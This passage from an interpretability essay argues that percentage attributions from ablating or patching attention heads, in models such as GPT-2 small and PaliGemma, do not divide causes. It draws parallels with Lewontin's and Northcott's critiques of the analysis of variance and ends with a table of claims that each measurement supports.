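A share measured on one prompt may not carry over to others. Zeroing PaliGemma's eight heads flips 95.9% of the examples when the question is what colour the object usually is. When the question is what colour the object in the picture is, it changes only 0.8% of the answers for the same images.

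Lietzow and colleagues repeated their search on a second set of images, with oddities such as a cube-shaped watermelon. The search selected seven of the original eight heads, but zeroing those seven flipped only 10 of 17 examples (59%). The selection of heads seems to carry over to new images better than the size of their effect, although 17 examples are too few for a precise estimate and the new questions were harder.

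All these problems can arise even when the formula for a percentage looks unambiguous. In a set of patching experiments on a Go-playing network, the researcher took activations from a source run, inserted them into a target run, and reported each result as

(log p(patched) − log p(target)) / (log p(source) − log p(target)),

where p is the probability of the move under study. This is Zhang and Nanda's scaling applied to log-probabilities, so 100% means full restoration. The researcher described it as meaning that the patch is responsible for the whole effect.

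A patch with a 100% effect need not be the only relevant patch. One reader argued that if we divide the network into patches that don't overlap, their percentages should sum to 100%, but some could be negative, so the positive ones could sum to more than 100%. The reader's conclusion is right, but the percentages need not sum to 100%. In an OR network, patching either head alone gives 100%, so the sum is 200% without any negative effects.

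Large positive and negative effects occur together in GPT-2 small, where L9H9 and L10H7 have large denoising scores with opposite signs. The reader had also guessed that this would be rare.

### The same dispute in biology

Biologists argued about percentages of this kind decades earlier. Geneticists often divide the variation in a trait, such as height, between genes and environment. Lewontin's *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974) argues that dividing the variation does not divide the causes.

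Lewontin argues that when causes interact, nobody can assign quantities to them in an individual case. If two men build a wall and both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting bricks. But if one mixes the mortar while the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin thinks it equally absurd to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes.

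The analysis of variance replaces this question with one about a population. For an individual with trait value Y, it starts from

Y − m = (G − m) + (E − m) + GE + e.

Here m is the population average, G is the average for everyone with the same genes, E is the average for everyone in the same environment, GE is the interaction between the two, and e is the remaining variation. Lewontin calls the equation tautological because the definitions of GE and e guarantee that it balances. He also points out that G is an average over the environments in the population, so the share of variation attributed to genes depends on those environments. The environment's share likewise depends on the genes in the population.

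The OR network shows that such shares can be misleading. Suppose an experimenter independently ablates head A in half of all runs and head B in a tenth of them. The score is 1 unless both are ablated, and its variance is 0.0475. The analysis assigns about 5% of this variance to A, 47% to B and 47% to their interaction, although the heads are interchangeable. B's share is larger because ablating B changes the score whenever A is also ablated, which is half the time, while ablating A changes it only a tenth of the time.

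These shares also don't predict what happens when a source of variation is removed. If the experimenter ablates B in every run, the variance rises from 0.0475 to 0.25, even though B no longer varies. If B stays intact in every run, the variance falls to zero. Lewontin makes the same point with genotypes that respond differently to temperature. Keeping the temperature constant can increase the total variation if the genotypes differ more than usual at the chosen temperature.

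Lewontin makes an exception for cases where the differences between genotypes are the same in every environment. The effects are then additive, and the analysis does describe how the causes work. But he rejects the usual reasons for assuming additivity. He argues that an additive model, defended as a good first approximation, holds only near the point where the approximation is made. Attribution patching has the same limitation. Studies also often find little interaction, but he replies that a study covering a narrow range of environments will usually underestimate the interaction over the whole range. Random ablations in GPT-2 small could similarly miss the interaction between the name movers and the backups.

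The usual reply is that a percentage can still be informative about a stated population, even if it cannot divide one individual's height. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, illustrates this with a farmer who can choose among three strains of corn and three fertilisers. Changing the strain alters the average height by at most 10 cm, and changing the fertiliser by up to 60 cm. The fertiliser accounts for 97% of the variation, so the farmer would do well to concentrate on it.

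But the figure depends on the options. If the three fertilisers were all close to average and changed the height by at most 4 cm, their share would be 14%, even though corn would respond to fertiliser exactly as before. Similarly, a percentage from an ablation can help an analyst choose which heads to examine next on the same prompts, but using it to predict the results of other interventions requires further evidence.

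Northcott builds on a distinction that the philosopher Elliott Sober drew in 1988 between how much each cause contributed to an outcome and how much difference each one made. Forces such as gravity and electricity make separate contributions to a particle's acceleration, so we can measure and compare those contributions. But a cause can contribute everything and make no difference. In Sober's example, Holmes shoots Moriarty dead, but Watson would have killed him with his own revolver if Holmes had not fired.

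The name movers in GPT-2 small are a similar case to Holmes's. Their contribution is large when measured by direct logit attribution, but ablating them makes little difference because other heads compensate.

Sober concluded that different sciences apportion responsibility in different ways. Northcott argues that one definition covers them all. The efficacy of a cause is the level of the effect with that cause minus the level with some baseline in its place, under suitably constant background conditions. Holmes's shot has an efficacy of 1 − 0 = 1 if the baseline is no shot from either man, but 1 − 1 = 0 if the baseline is a shot from Watson. The two answers are consistent because they use different baselines.

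This definition fits ablation closely. The component's output is the cause, the replacement value is the baseline, and the rest of the network is the background. Zeroing and patching differ in their baselines, and noising and denoising differ in their backgrounds. For the name movers, freezing the eight backups at their original outputs is like stopping Watson from firing, and it raises the loss from 0.28 to 0.85. Each number measures the name movers' efficacy in a different comparison, so neither is their true efficacy.

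Northcott concludes that the analysis of variance is badly suited to measuring the strength of a cause, and repeats the argument for biologists in *Can ANOVA measure causal strength?* (2008). Philosophers still disagree about whether causation comes in degrees at all. Demirtas (2022) argues in *Causation comes in degrees* that it does, while others consider the idea an illusion. Even if one head can be more of a cause than another, the degrees need not sum to 100%.

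### Wordings

Phrases such as "accounts for" and "is responsible for" cause much of the confusion because they do not specify an experiment. To interpret "this head accounts for 40% of the effect", a reader needs to know what the researchers changed, what they replaced it with, whether the later layers could respond, how they measured the output, what the denominator was, and which prompts they used. The supported sentences below apply only to the prompts in the experiment, and the 40% figures are invented.

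| Measurement | A sentence it supports | A sentence it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Patch 17 heads together and divide by the effect of patching all heads | "This set recovers 80% of the effect when patched jointly, relative to patching all heads." | "This set is responsible for 80% of the model's ability to add." |
| Zero one head and count how many of the group's flips recur | "Zeroing L15H7 alone changes 60.3% of the answers that zeroing the whole group changes." | "The other seven heads do the remaining 39.7% of the work." |
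| Zero each head alone and count the group's flips that never recur | "For 85.5% of the answers that the group ablation changes, no single-head ablation is enough." | "In 85.5% of cases, the heads act as backups for each other." |
| Add the ten largest single effects and divide by the sum of all positive ones | "The ten largest single effects make up 29% of the positive total." | "Ablating these ten heads removes 29% of the shortcut." |
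| Divide a head's direct logit attribution by the logit difference | "The head's own output supplies 40% of the logit difference." | "Without this head, the logit difference would be 40% lower." |
| Zero one head, let later layers recompute, and divide the drop by the original logit difference | "Zeroing this head lowers the logit difference by 40%." | "The other components account for the remaining 60%." |
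| Divide a head's Shapley value by the joint effect | "Averaged over all orders of ablation, this head receives 40% of the joint effect." | "Ablating this head alone produces 40% of the joint effect." |
| Ablate heads at random and divide the variance in the output | "Across ablations drawn in this way, this head's presence or absence explains 40% of the variance." | "This head causes 40% of the behaviour." |
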